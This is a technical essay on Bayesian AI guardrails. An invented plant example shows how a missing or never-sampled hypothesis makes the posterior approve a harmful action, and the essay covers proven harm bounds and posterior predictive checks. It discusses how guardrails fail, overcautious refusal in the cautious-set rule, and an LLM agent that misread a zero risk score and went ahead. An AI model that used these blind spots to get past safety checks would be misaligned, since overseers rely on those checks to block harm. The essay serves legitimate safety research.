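# Predictive checks as alarms for missing hypotheses in Bayesian AI guardrails

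## How a Bayesian guardrail can lack the right explanation

A Bayesian guardrail is a safety check on the actions of an AI system. It estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, the guardrail refuses the action and a safe fallback takes over. To make the estimate, the guardrail averages the harm predictions of many rival hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its probability given the data. Each hypothesis is a complete probabilistic account of how observations and harms arise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a guardrail as one use of a "Scientist AI", a system that learns to explain data and has no goals of its own.

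Averaging over explanations keeps a possible harm in the estimate while the evidence is undecided. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training may leave a neural network with either one. If it learns the one that predicts no harm, its harm estimate will be near zero, while an average over both will not. But the average covers only the hypotheses included in it. If these include neither the true explanation nor anything close to it, the estimate can be low, confident and wrong.

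### A plant with three explanations

In an invented example, an AI system runs an industrial plant where each shift ends steady, warm, or with a pressure spike. There are three possible hypotheses about the plant, A, B, and C, and C is true. The system proposes a high-load run, which is more dangerous under some hypotheses than others.

| Hypothesis | Steady | Warm | Spike | Harm from the high-load run |
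|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| C (true) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The guardrail refuses any action whose estimated harm probability is above 0.01. Its data are 100 past shifts, of which 85 ended steady, 10 warm and 5 with a spike. These proportions match C exactly to keep the arithmetic simple; real data would scatter around them. The shifts are independent under every hypothesis.

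Anyone who knew that C was true would refuse the run, since 0.20 is twenty times the threshold. The guardrail does not use C, for a different reason in each of the example's two variants. In variant one, the designers never thought of C, so it has no prior probability, and A and B have 0.5 each. In variant two, C has a prior probability of 0.01, and A and B have 0.495 each, but the algorithm that searches for good hypotheses never finds C.

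### From prior to posterior

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in. In the plant example, the priors are stipulated. In the Scientist AI proposal, simpler hypotheses get higher priors. The prior falls exponentially with the length of the hypothesis in some chosen language, so ten extra bits divide the prior by 1,024.

The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data that in fact arrived. For A it is

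$$0.90^{85}\times 0.099^{10}\times 0.001^{5}\approx 1.2\times 10^{-29},$$

and the same calculation gives about $5.6\times 10^{-31}$ for B. Numbers this small are no cause for concern in themselves. Any particular sequence of 100 shifts is improbable, and even C, the truth, gives this one only $3.1\times 10^{-23}$. What matters for the comparison of A with B is the ratio, and A's likelihood is about 21 times B's.

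Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$, the posterior probability is

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(h)\,P(D\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(D\mid h')}.$$

The numerator of Bayes' rule is the prior times the likelihood. The denominator is the sum of that product over all the hypotheses, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. It is called the normalising constant, partition function or marginal likelihood. In variant one, the numerators are about $5.8\times 10^{-30}$ for A and $2.8\times 10^{-31}$ for B. Dividing each by the normalising constant, which is their total, gives posterior probabilities of 0.954 and 0.046.

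The estimate of harm is then the posterior average:

$$0.954\times 0.001+0.046\times 0.002\approx 0.00105.$$

This is about a tenth of the threshold, so the guardrail approves the high-load run. The true probability of harm is about 190 times the estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls a rule that applies a threshold to this average a posterior predictive guardrail, and compares it with more cautious rules that use the highest probability of harm predicted by any plausible hypothesis. Those rules would also approve the run, because the highest prediction available is B's 0.002 and no weighting of A and B can exceed it.

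The normalising constant is easy to compute for three hypotheses but infeasible to compute for all the hypotheses a real guardrail would need. For example, finding the probability that it has rained, given wet grass, requires summing over every other way the grass could have got wet, including a sprinkler that nobody mentioned, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Practical designs therefore rely on a sampler, which is an algorithm, often a neural network, that draws hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. It can learn to do this from the prior times the likelihood, without the normalising constant. The guardrail then averages the harm predictions over the draws. In variant one, a good sampler would return A in about 954 of 1,000 draws and B in the other 46, and the average would again be about 0.00105.

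### How normalising hides a bad fit

Under both A and B, the expected rate is one spike in a thousand shifts, but the plant had five in a hundred. This mismatch greatly lowers both likelihoods, because the spikes multiply each one by $0.001^5$, or $10^{-15}$. But the factor is the same for both, so it appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. Removing the five spikes from the data would not change the posterior probability of A, which is 0.954. If the probability of a spike were one in a million under both A and B, with the difference going to warm shifts, their likelihoods would fall by roughly another factor of $10^{15}$, but the posterior probability of A would only rise from 0.954 to 0.956.

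A posterior cannot show that an explanation is missing, because it sums to one over the hypotheses present, however badly they all fit. When they all fit badly, the normalising constant shrinks, but dividing by it discards that information. Looking at the constant itself is not enough either. It is tiny for any long series of observations, so one would have to know how large it should have been.

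A posterior probability of 0.95 for A therefore means that if the truth is either A or B, it is very probably A. Statisticians have long worried about how easily people forget this condition. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) objects to the view of science as the steady updating of probabilities over competing models, because this view assumes that one of those models is true. The concern is that people will choose among the models they have, or average over them, and stop trying to refute them. The paper recommends predictive checks, which compare the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model.

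### Why more data do not help

One might hope that the trouble would pass as the plant logs more shifts. To see why it gets worse, one needs a measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and another distribution $Q$ over outcomes $x$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

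The divergence is the average amount per observation by which the log-likelihood under the truth exceeds that under $Q$, when the truth generates the data. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

For C against A, the steady shifts contribute $-0.049$, because A predicts them slightly better than C does. The warm shifts contribute $0.001$ and the spikes $0.196$, for a total of 0.148 nats per shift. For C against B, the total is 0.178. Almost all of the distance between A and the truth therefore comes from the spikes, which occur in one shift out of twenty. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (2014) suggests interpreting the divergence as a measure of the average likelihood of seeing infinite data with the true frequencies if the wrong model had produced them. For A this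 average is $e^{-0.148}$, or about 0.86 per shift, compared with 1 for a perfect model. Over a hundred shifts, this compounds to about $4 \times 10^{-7}$.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With A as the truth and C as the rival, it is only 0.047, because a plant that followed A would produce hardly any spikes, and each shift without a spike is only weak evidence against C.

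As Bengio and colleagues point out in their oracle paper, the KL divergence between the truth and a rival is also the average amount by which each independent observation raises the log posterior odds of the truth over that rival. Over the 100 shifts, C gains 14.8 nats on A, which makes its likelihood about 2.7 million times A's. If C is among the hypotheses compared and has a reasonable prior probability, it ends up far more probable than A.

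Without C, the same quantity determines which of the remaining hypotheses the posterior favours. A is closer to the truth than B by 0.030 nats per shift, which adds up to 3.03 nats over 100 shifts and gives the factor of $e^{3.03} \approx 21$ in A's favour. When the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis has the smallest divergence from the truth. After 300 shifts in the same proportions, A would have a posterior probability of 0.9999, and the harm estimate would have settled at 0.001. The 0.148 nats that still separate A from the truth do not affect this result. The extra data would raise the guardrail's probability for a false hypothesis without making its harm estimate any more accurate.

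However, an average does not guarantee the result for any single data set. Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, make this point about cosmology, where there is only one universe to observe. The divergence gives the mean of the log-likelihood ratio but not how often a particular data set will favour the wrong model. The same problem arises in the plant example. Under C, ten shifts in a row pass without a spike about 60 per cent of the time, and an alarm that relies on spikes cannot go off until one occurs. Unless nearly all ten shifts were warm, such a spike-free run also counts as evidence for A over C.

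### Outside the space, or never drawn

The two variants of the example illustrate different failures. In variant one, the right explanation lies outside the hypothesis space, so its prior is zero and its posterior stays zero regardless of how much data or computing power is added. Someone has to think of a new hypothesis. In variant two, the exact posterior is correct, but the search fails. A prior of 0.01 and five spikes give C a posterior probability of 0.99998, and a guardrail that computed the average exactly would put the harm at 0.20 and refuse. A sampler that never draws C returns A and B in the old proportions of 0.95 to 0.05, so the guardrail approves the run with the same estimate of 0.00105. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between errors in the posterior itself, which can come from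 misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and errors in the network's approximation to it, which is limited by computing power.

In variant two, if the sampler had included C from the start, a single spike on the first shift would have raised C's probability from 0.01 to 0.34 and the harm estimate to about 0.07, well over the threshold. But a sampler can miss even a hypothesis with overwhelming posterior probability. The Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues compares the hypothesis space to a landscape in which altitude stands for probability, and training the sampler to a visually impaired person's search for all the mountains with only an altimeter. The altimeter gives the height of the spot where the person stands. Patterns in the terrain may suggest where to look next, but only visiting every spot would guarantee that every mountain has been found. The paper proposes starting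 the search from all the theories that human scientists have already put forward. This would prevent the failure in variant two if an engineer had once written C down. It would also help in variant one, provided that the designers admitted the engineer's theory to the hypothesis space.

The two failures produce the same draws, the same harm estimate and the same approval. Someone can tell them apart only by considering C explicitly and multiplying its prior by its likelihood. The product is zero in variant one and about 50,000 times the total for A and B in variant two.

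No proof shows that published designs avoid this problem. Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove a safety theorem that measures safety against the posterior, but they leave open whether the posterior itself accounts for the relevant hazards. At the plant, an alarm could at least respond to the number of spikes, since A and B each predict an average of 0.1 in 100 shifts and there were five. But each high-load run has a 0.20 chance of causing harm, so if the runs are independent, three approvals bring the chance of at least one harm to 49 per cent. The remaining question is whether the alarm can force a refusal before an approved run causes harm.

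## What published guardrail designs guarantee, and what they assume

"Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" (Bengio et al., UAI 2025) gives the main proven bounds on the probability of harm for Bayesian guardrails. It motivates them with a committee whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If even the most pessimistic member puts the risk of an action below the threshold, the member with the correct theory does too, so the true risk is below the threshold. At the plant, the guardrail's hypotheses don't include the correct one, so this argument doesn't apply.

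### A bound for independent data

The simplest bound assumes that the list of distinct hypotheses is finite or countable, that it includes the truth, $h^*$, with a positive prior probability, and that the observations are independent draws from $h^*$. Joseph Doob's 1949 consistency theorem then guarantees that the posterior probability of $h^*$ tends to one as data accumulate, so it eventually stays above that of every other hypothesis.

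Write $r(h)$ for the probability of harm that hypothesis $h$ assigns to the proposed action. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by its $r(h)$ and picks the hypothesis $\tilde h$ with the largest product. Once the truth has the highest posterior, two inequalities hold:

$$P(h^*\mid D)\,r(\tilde h)\;\ge\;P(\tilde h\mid D)\,r(\tilde h)\;\ge\;P(h^*\mid D)\,r(h^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no hypothesis is more probable than $h^*$, and the right inequality holds because $\tilde h$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(h^*\mid D)$ gives $r(h^*)\le r(\tilde h)$, so the true probability of harm is no higher than the one the guardrail uses.

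Variant two of the plant example meets these conditions if an exact calculation replaces the faulty sampler. After the 100 shifts, C's product is about 0.20 and A's is about $2\times10^{-8}$, so the guardrail selects C and blocks the high-load run.

The theorem does not specify when the guarantee begins. With a prior of 0.01, C starts 3.9 nats behind A and gains an average of 0.148 nats per shift, so it needs roughly 26 shifts to catch up. The rule refuses the run even before the first shift, because C's product of 0.002 is already the largest of the three, but the bound does not guarantee this.

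### A floor under the posterior of the truth

Assuming that observations are independent is a poor fit for an AI agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. Without that assumption, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis may not approach one, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to fall close to zero.

Their proof follows the inverse of the truth's posterior, $W_t = 1/P(h^*\mid D_t)$, where $D_t$ is the data up to time $t$. If the truth generates the data, the expected value of $W$ after the next observation is never higher than its present value. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale. In variant two, C starts with a probability of 0.01, so $W$ starts at 100. The first shift can change it in three ways:

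| First shift | Chance under C | Posterior of C afterwards | $W$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.85 | 0.0100 | 100.0 |
| Warm | 0.10 | 0.0067 | 148.5 |
| Spike | 0.05 | 0.3356 | 2.98 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is $85 + 14.85 + 0.15 = 100$, the starting value of $W$. The two match because each outcome multiplies $W$ by the probability that the whole mixture of hypotheses assigned to it, divided by the probability that C assigned to it. Averaging under C cancels the denominator and leaves the mixture's probabilities, which sum to one.

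Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how far such a process can rise. A non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most $1/k$ of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had a better than one in $k$ chance of multiplying by $k$, a buyer could expect a profit by waiting for that moment to sell. Setting $k=1/\delta$ and turning $W$ back into a probability gives

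$$\Pr\big(P(h^*\mid D_t)\ge\delta\,P(h^*)\ \text{for all }t\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and a prior of 0.01, the posterior of C has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling below 0.0005, however long the plant runs.

### The cautious set

A guardrail can use this floor by considering every hypothesis that might still be true. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and adds each one to a cautious set if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha=1$, only the top hypothesis is included. A smaller $\alpha$ can admit more. Any hypothesis with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ qualifies, because the combined posterior never exceeds one.

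If $\alpha<\delta P(h^*)$, the floor keeps the truth in the set at all times with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it is there,

$$r(h^*)\;\le\;\max_{h\ \text{in the cautious set}} r(h).$$

The guardrail refuses if this maximum exceeds its threshold. In variant two, with exact inference and $\alpha$ just under 0.0005, the set contains A, B and C before the plant has logged any shifts. The maximum is 0.20, so the guardrail refuses. A guardrail that averages would estimate the harm at 0.0035 and approve. C would leave the set only after about 70 shifts without a spike, in the usual mix of steady and warm shifts. If C is true, the chance that the log starts with such a run is a little under 3 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent the bound allows.

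Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker bound that doesn't use the cautious set. It is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(h^*)$. For variant two after 100 shifts, this bound is about 400. The cautious set matters because a bound on a probability is useless once it exceeds one.

To use the set, the designer must choose $\alpha$ below a fraction of the true hypothesis's prior without knowing which hypothesis is true. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of description, allowing for a true hypothesis ten bits longer means dividing $\alpha$ by 1,024. A smaller $\alpha$ enlarges the set, and a single hypothesis in it that assigns too high a probability of harm is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also note that computing the set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

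### When the truth has no prior probability

In variant one, C has a prior of zero, so each proof fails. In the bound for independent data, the posterior of the truth is zero, so the left-hand inequality is false and the final division is impossible. In the supermartingale argument, $W$ starts at one divided by zero, and the lower bound, $\delta$ times the prior, is zero. For the cautious set, $\alpha$ would have to be negative. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, which summarises the work for a wider audience, describes the condition these proofs need as "a sufficiently broad prior".

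The rules still produce numbers when the condition fails. After 100 shifts, the products of posterior and harm probability are 0.00095 for A and 0.00009 for B. The guardrail for independent data therefore picks A and estimates the harm probability as 0.001, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.00105. The maximum over the cautious set is still B's 0.002, however small $\alpha$ is, and both rules approve the run.

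Bengio and colleagues note that when the true hypothesis is missing from the set, the posterior for independent data converges on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as it did on A. They do not extend the harm bound to this case. The bound could not hold there in general, because the hypothesis that best predicts past observations among those available can still be badly wrong about harm. For example, A is the closest hypothesis to C but understates the harm by a factor of 200.

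The posterior may never settle if the prior excludes the true hypothesis. The paper's appendix gives the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two coins, with equal and opposite biases. Suppose these coins land heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each head then multiplies the odds on the first coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. After 100 tosses, a difference of ten between the numbers of heads and tails is ordinary, and it gives one of the two false hypotheses odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. If the tosses continue for ever, the posterior will come arbitrarily close to certainty about each coin infinitely often. If the two hypotheses disagreed about whether an action was harmful, a guardrail that used the posterior average could switch between confident approval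 and confident refusal for ever.

A complete account of the world is too large to compute with, so Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might loosen the requirement of a positive prior on one model that is correct in every respect. The oracle paper lists this as an open problem, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet proved such a bound.

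### The exploding bandit

The oracle paper tests the rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Each episode has ten arms and lasts at most 25 steps. Every arm has ten binary features that the agent can see. Ten hidden binary weights determine which features contribute to an arm's average reward, and the agent receives that average plus random noise with a variance of one. The agent starts by giving each of the 1,024 possible sets of weights the same probability and updates these probabilities after every reward.

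The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a set limit. The explosion represents harm and ends the episode. Bengio and colleagues set the limit near the average reward they expect from the best arm. An arm whose average equals the limit has an even chance of exploding each time it is chosen. The agent tends to choose arms with high expected rewards, which are the dangerous ones. This imitates a conflict between safety and a user's interest, such as profit.

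The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several rejection thresholds. Two used the rules above, based on the largest product and the cautious set. The third used the posterior average, and the fourth used the true weights, which were not available to the others. A guardrail could forbid any arm, and the episode ended if it forbade all ten.

Even the cheating guardrail was safe only at low thresholds. When its threshold was a harm probability of 0.1 per step, explosions were common. An agent that took exactly that risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. With the averaging guardrail, there were no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds, and the agent generally earned less reward than with the cheating guardrail.

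The cautious set's behaviour depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near one, it rarely refused anything and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near zero, it refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The largest-product rule was about as conservative as the cautious set with a small $\alpha$, although the data violated the independence assumption in the rule's proof.

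With a prior of 1/1,024 on the true weights, the cautious set's bound gives a nontrivial guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, which is a small part of this range. At larger values, the estimated harm still exceeded the true harm much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. The high overall rate of overestimation came from less dangerous actions, for which overestimating harm does not improve safety.

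The true weights were always among the 1,024 candidates, and the problem was small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. The results therefore cover uncertainty among hypotheses that include the true one, not cases where it is missing. A co-author who introduced the paper by Bengio and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, called it basically maths plus some toy experiments. He said it assumes access to a Bayesian oracle, and he expected readers to question how anyone would get one.

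### Safety measured against the posterior

In a 2026 paper on a disinterested AI predictor, Bengio and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero and elsewhere describe a design for such an oracle. Their Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements in natural language. Ordinary program code around it controls whether the system releases an answer. If releasing it looks too dangerous, the system outputs "noprediction", which can trigger a safe fallback.

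The test for danger compares releasing an answer with withholding it. For a probability $p$, the log-odds, or logit, is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, the guardrail computes

$$\Delta=\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit}Q(\text{harm}\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(\text{harm}\mid\text{abstain})\big)$$

and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a set threshold. Both estimates treat the decision as an intervention, so they count the harm that the release would cause and not merely what it would reveal about the world. The rule assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice. Where inaction is itself risky, Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis, and when the guardrail is judging an agent's actions, there must be a conservative default to fall back on.

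Suppose the plant's fallback has a harm probability of 0.001. The high-load run's true harm probability of 0.20 exceeds that by 5.5 in log-odds, but the estimate from A and B alone, 0.00105, exceeds it by only 0.05. A threshold of 2.3, which corresponds to the plant's limit of 0.01, would stop the run based on the true probability but allow it based on the estimate.

The paper's safety theorem does not correct this error, because it uses the exact posterior to define danger. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, according to that posterior, deploying it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm above a system-wide limit. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor. The bound is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the training target about equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase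 such a fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that the fraction is small because sustained harm requires a rare, coordinated pattern of errors. They expect the factor to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

In variant one, a Predictor that reproduced the posterior perfectly would approve the high-load run. For that one decision, the posterior puts the excess at 0.05, so the Predictor would count as safe under any system-wide limit above 0.05, even though the true excess is 5.5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap when they leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. They also separately assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior keeps the total risk of a deployment below the limit. This assumption is needed because many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk.

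The paper excludes variant one by assuming that every causal model in its class has a positive prior and that at least one of them is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by noting that the language they use for the models includes natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so it can express every known scientific model.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the truth has some prior probability, but with finite data that may not be enough. Under their length-based prior, if C took 100 more bits to write down than A, it would start 69 nats behind and, gaining 0.148 nats per shift, would need about 470 shifts to catch up. For most of that time, a guardrail that averaged exactly over all three hypotheses would keep approving the high-load run. The plant would probably suffer harm long before the theorems about the limit were of any help, even though C's prior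 would be positive and the theorems would hold.

### Approximation error and abstention

In variant two, only the approximation to the posterior is wrong. Bengio emphasises that more computing power brings such approximations closer to the true posterior, without requiring unlimited data.

In an appendix on intractable inference and finite data, Bengio and colleagues offer three protections to use until the approximation is good enough. The system can average over several sets of sampled explanations to reduce the approximation error, and it can add a safety margin proportional to that error. In safety-critical settings, it should preferably abstain when uncertainty is large.

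At the plant, adding a margin of 0.009 to the estimate of 0.00105 would be enough to force a refusal, but someone would have to know that the margin was needed. A sampler that never finds C returns only A and B, whose harm predictions are 0.001 and 0.002. These draws agree closely, and averaging more of them gives the same answer with even less scatter, so nothing in them indicates that the error is 0.199.

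Bengio and colleagues define a related property, epistemic caution, under which the Predictor should rarely be confident when the exact posterior is not. Variant two violates it because the Predictor's probability of harm is close to zero, while the exact posterior's is 0.20. Variant one does not violate it, because the exact posterior is confident in the same wrong answer. Their guarantee of caution applies to typical queries, and they accept that overconfident answers may remain on rare ones. They compare these errors to the failures of established scientific theories under previously untested conditions.

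The paper argues that dangerous Predictors are rare because errors are hard to coordinate. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if its guardrail makes the wrong call on 100 critical turns for each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper stresses that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Errors caused by a missing hypothesis are not independent. Without C, the guardrail underestimates the harm of every high-load run for the same reason, so 10,000 wrong approvals need no more coordination than one. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power from its scope, but it is unclear whether that exclusion covers a single omission with many consequences.

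A low risk estimate can also mislead the agent that receives it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an LLM agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The agent consulted a different predictive guardrail, SafePred, which returned a risk score of zero. The agent took this to mean that all the procedural conditions had been met, which SafePred had not checked, and went ahead with its original action. This single case doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

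### Whether any design checks the fit

Neither the oracle paper nor the 2026 paper includes a check of fit, which would compare the data with what the current hypotheses predict. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes surrounding the Predictor with controls partly independent of it. At the plant, this would help if one of those controls responded to pressure spikes without relying on A and B, but that control would not show that the Predictor's own hypotheses had failed.

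Several measures in the 2026 paper come close to a check for missing hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues recommend data-quality checks to flag suspicious observations, because the software that prepares the training data may introduce errors. Such a check might well flag the plant's five spikes, which are very improbable under both A and B. But an engineer looking for faulty records might then delete the spikes, which provide nearly all the evidence against A and B. Bengio and colleagues also propose, as future work, a separate estimator of the Predictor's error relative to the posterior, but that error is zero in variant one, so an accurate estimator would raise no alarm.

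They also suggest testing whether dangerous Predictors are as rare as the theorem requires by searching for them among Predictors with similar training losses. Because the posterior still defines what is dangerous, this search would miss a Predictor that shared the posterior's blind spot.

Bengio and colleagues come closest to a check of fit when they briefly mention calibration metrics, which compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. They list these metrics among the acceptable criteria for deciding what the system may release. For the plant's spikes, such a metric would compare a predicted rate of 0.001 with an observed rate of 0.05 in both variants. But Bengio and colleagues do not require the guardrail to use a calibration metric or specify a score at which it must refuse.

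## Running a predictive check

A predictive check tests whether a guardrail's hypotheses could plausibly have produced the data that it learned from. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe how to run one by simulation:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior.
2. Use that hypothesis to simulate a replicated data set of the same size as the real one.
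3. Compute a chosen number, the statistic, from the replicated data.
4. Repeat many times, and see where the statistic of the real data falls among the simulated values.

The p-value is the fraction of simulated values that are at least as large as the real one. A p-value close to zero means that the hypotheses almost never produce data as extreme as the real data.

At the plant, the statistic is the number of pressure spikes. In variant one, 1,000 draws, nearly all of them A, produce 1,000 imaginary logs of 100 shifts each. The real log contains five spikes, while about 905 of the imaginary logs contain none, 91 contain one, and four or five contain two or more.

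A thousand simulations can show that the p-value is probably below 0.003, but not how far below. It would take about 14 million imaginary logs, on average, to get one with five spikes or more. When the tail probability under each hypothesis is easy to calculate, Gelman and colleagues suggest averaging those probabilities over the draws instead. Under A it is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.001^{k}\,0.999^{100-k}\approx 7\times10^{-8},$$

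or about 7 in 100 million. B has the same spike rate, so it gives the same answer, and so does any weighted average of the two.

The result also depends on what counts as a repetition of the study. The imaginary logs all have 100 shifts because the real one does. If the operators had decided in advance to stop at the fifth spike, every repetition would contain exactly five spikes, so counting them would be useless and the check would have to use the number of shifts before the fifth spike instead. The statistician Donald Rubin made this point in a comment printed with the paper by Gelman and colleagues, with the example of an experiment that stops as soon as its result looks significant.

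### Checking the prior or the posterior

The statistician George Box set out an earlier version of the check in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He started from the two parts into which a Bayesian model factors:

$$P(h,D)=P(h\mid D)\,P(D).$$

The posterior, $P(h\mid D)$, is used to estimate which hypothesis is true. The other factor, $P(D)$, is the normalising constant from Bayes' rule, and it is used to criticise the model. The model implies which values of $P(D)$ to expect, and the observed value can be compared with them. For example, if A were the only hypothesis and it were true, the logarithm of $P(D)$ for 100 shifts would average −33, with a standard deviation of 7. The plant's actual shift log gives −67.

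Box (1982) described scientific work as an alternation between these two kinds of inference. In his view, Bayesian methods completely solve the problem of estimation and can help to compare the plausibility of several models. But every Bayesian conclusion is conditional on the models considered, so the most essential part of criticism must instead be justified by how often a model would produce data like those observed. Bailey and Box (1980) wrote in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* that inferences from the posterior are appropriate only after a predictive check has failed to discredit the model. In variant one, the guardrail goes straight to estimation, although the spike count discredits both of its hypotheses.

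Box's check draws hypotheses from the prior. The posterior predictive check draws them from the posterior, as in the four steps above. Irwin Guttman introduced it in 1967, and Rubin gave it a formal Bayesian definition in 1984. If $T$ is the statistic and $D^{\text{rep}}$ is a replicated data set, the two p-values are

$$p_{\text{prior}}=\sum_h P(h)\,\Pr\big(T(D^{\text{rep}})\ge T(D)\mid h\big),$$

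$$p_{\text{post}}=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,\Pr\big(T(D^{\text{rep}})\ge T(D)\mid h\big).$$

The prior and posterior p-values differ only in how they weight the hypotheses. The weights don't affect the p-value for the spike count in variant one, but they do in variant two. Under C, a log of 100 shifts has five or more spikes with a probability of 0.56. With exact inference, C has a weight of only 0.01 in the prior p-value, which is about 0.006, but nearly all the weight in the posterior p-value, which is 0.56. Box's check raises an alarm because the prior gave the truth only a 1 per cent chance, while the posterior check raises none because the hypotheses, as now weighted, fit well. Gelman and colleagues say that using the posterior check means treating the prior as an outmoded first guess, while using Box's check means treating it as a true population distribution.

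They illustrate the difference with 100 measurements from a bell curve of known width and unknown centre. To express ignorance, they use a prior that lets the centre lie anywhere between about −100,000 and 100,000. The measurements average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1. In the posterior check, 15 per cent of replicated data sets have a larger maximum, so the model passes. In the prior check, 8.1 is far smaller than the maxima expected from such a wide prior, so the model fails, even though the prior hardly affects the conclusions about the centre.

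The posterior check is closer to the practical question for a guardrail about to rely on its posterior. It also covers sampler errors. When the sampler in variant two never draws C, the replicated logs come only from A and B, and the p-value falls back to 7 in 100 million. Blei (2011), in *Posterior Predictive Checks*, counts this as an advantage because the check then tests the approximate inference as well as the model. Drawing directly from the designers' prior would bypass the sampler and miss its failure. The posterior check raises an alarm in both variants, but identifying the fault takes a separate investigation.

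### Statistics that depend on the hypothesis

A spike count depends only on the data. Gelman and colleagues extended the check to statistics that also depend on the hypothesis, which they call discrepancies. An example is the chi-squared discrepancy, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. For the plant's three outcomes, it is

$$T(D,h)=\sum_x\frac{\big(n_x-100\,P(x\mid h)\big)^2}{100\,P(x\mid h)},$$

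where $n_x$ is the number of shifts that ended in outcome $x$. Under A the real log scores 240.4, of which the spikes contribute 240.1. Under B it scores 245.3.

There is no longer a single observed value to compare with the simulations, so each drawn hypothesis scores both the real data and its own replicated data. The p-value is the probability that the replicated data score at least as high:

$$p_{\text{post}}=\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,\Pr\big(T(D^{\text{rep}},h)\ge T(D,h)\mid h\big).$$

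An imaginary log from A or B scores 2 on average against the hypothesis that produced it. The p-value is about 6 in 100 million, almost the same as for the spike count.

Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the two scores against each other, with one point for each draw. The p-value is the share of points on or above the diagonal, and the plot also shows how far apart the scores are. The designer can use the same replicated data to check any number of discrepancies, but choosing discrepancies that would reveal a dangerous error is a separate problem.

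### Using the data twice

A p-value is calibrated if it is uniformly distributed when the model is true. It then falls below 0.05 in 5 per cent of data sets, so a designer can set the false-alarm rate of a single check by choosing the threshold. With a continuous statistic, Box's p-value is calibrated when the prior and the model correctly describe how hypotheses and data arise. The posterior p-value generally isn't calibrated, because it uses the same data to update the hypotheses and to test them.

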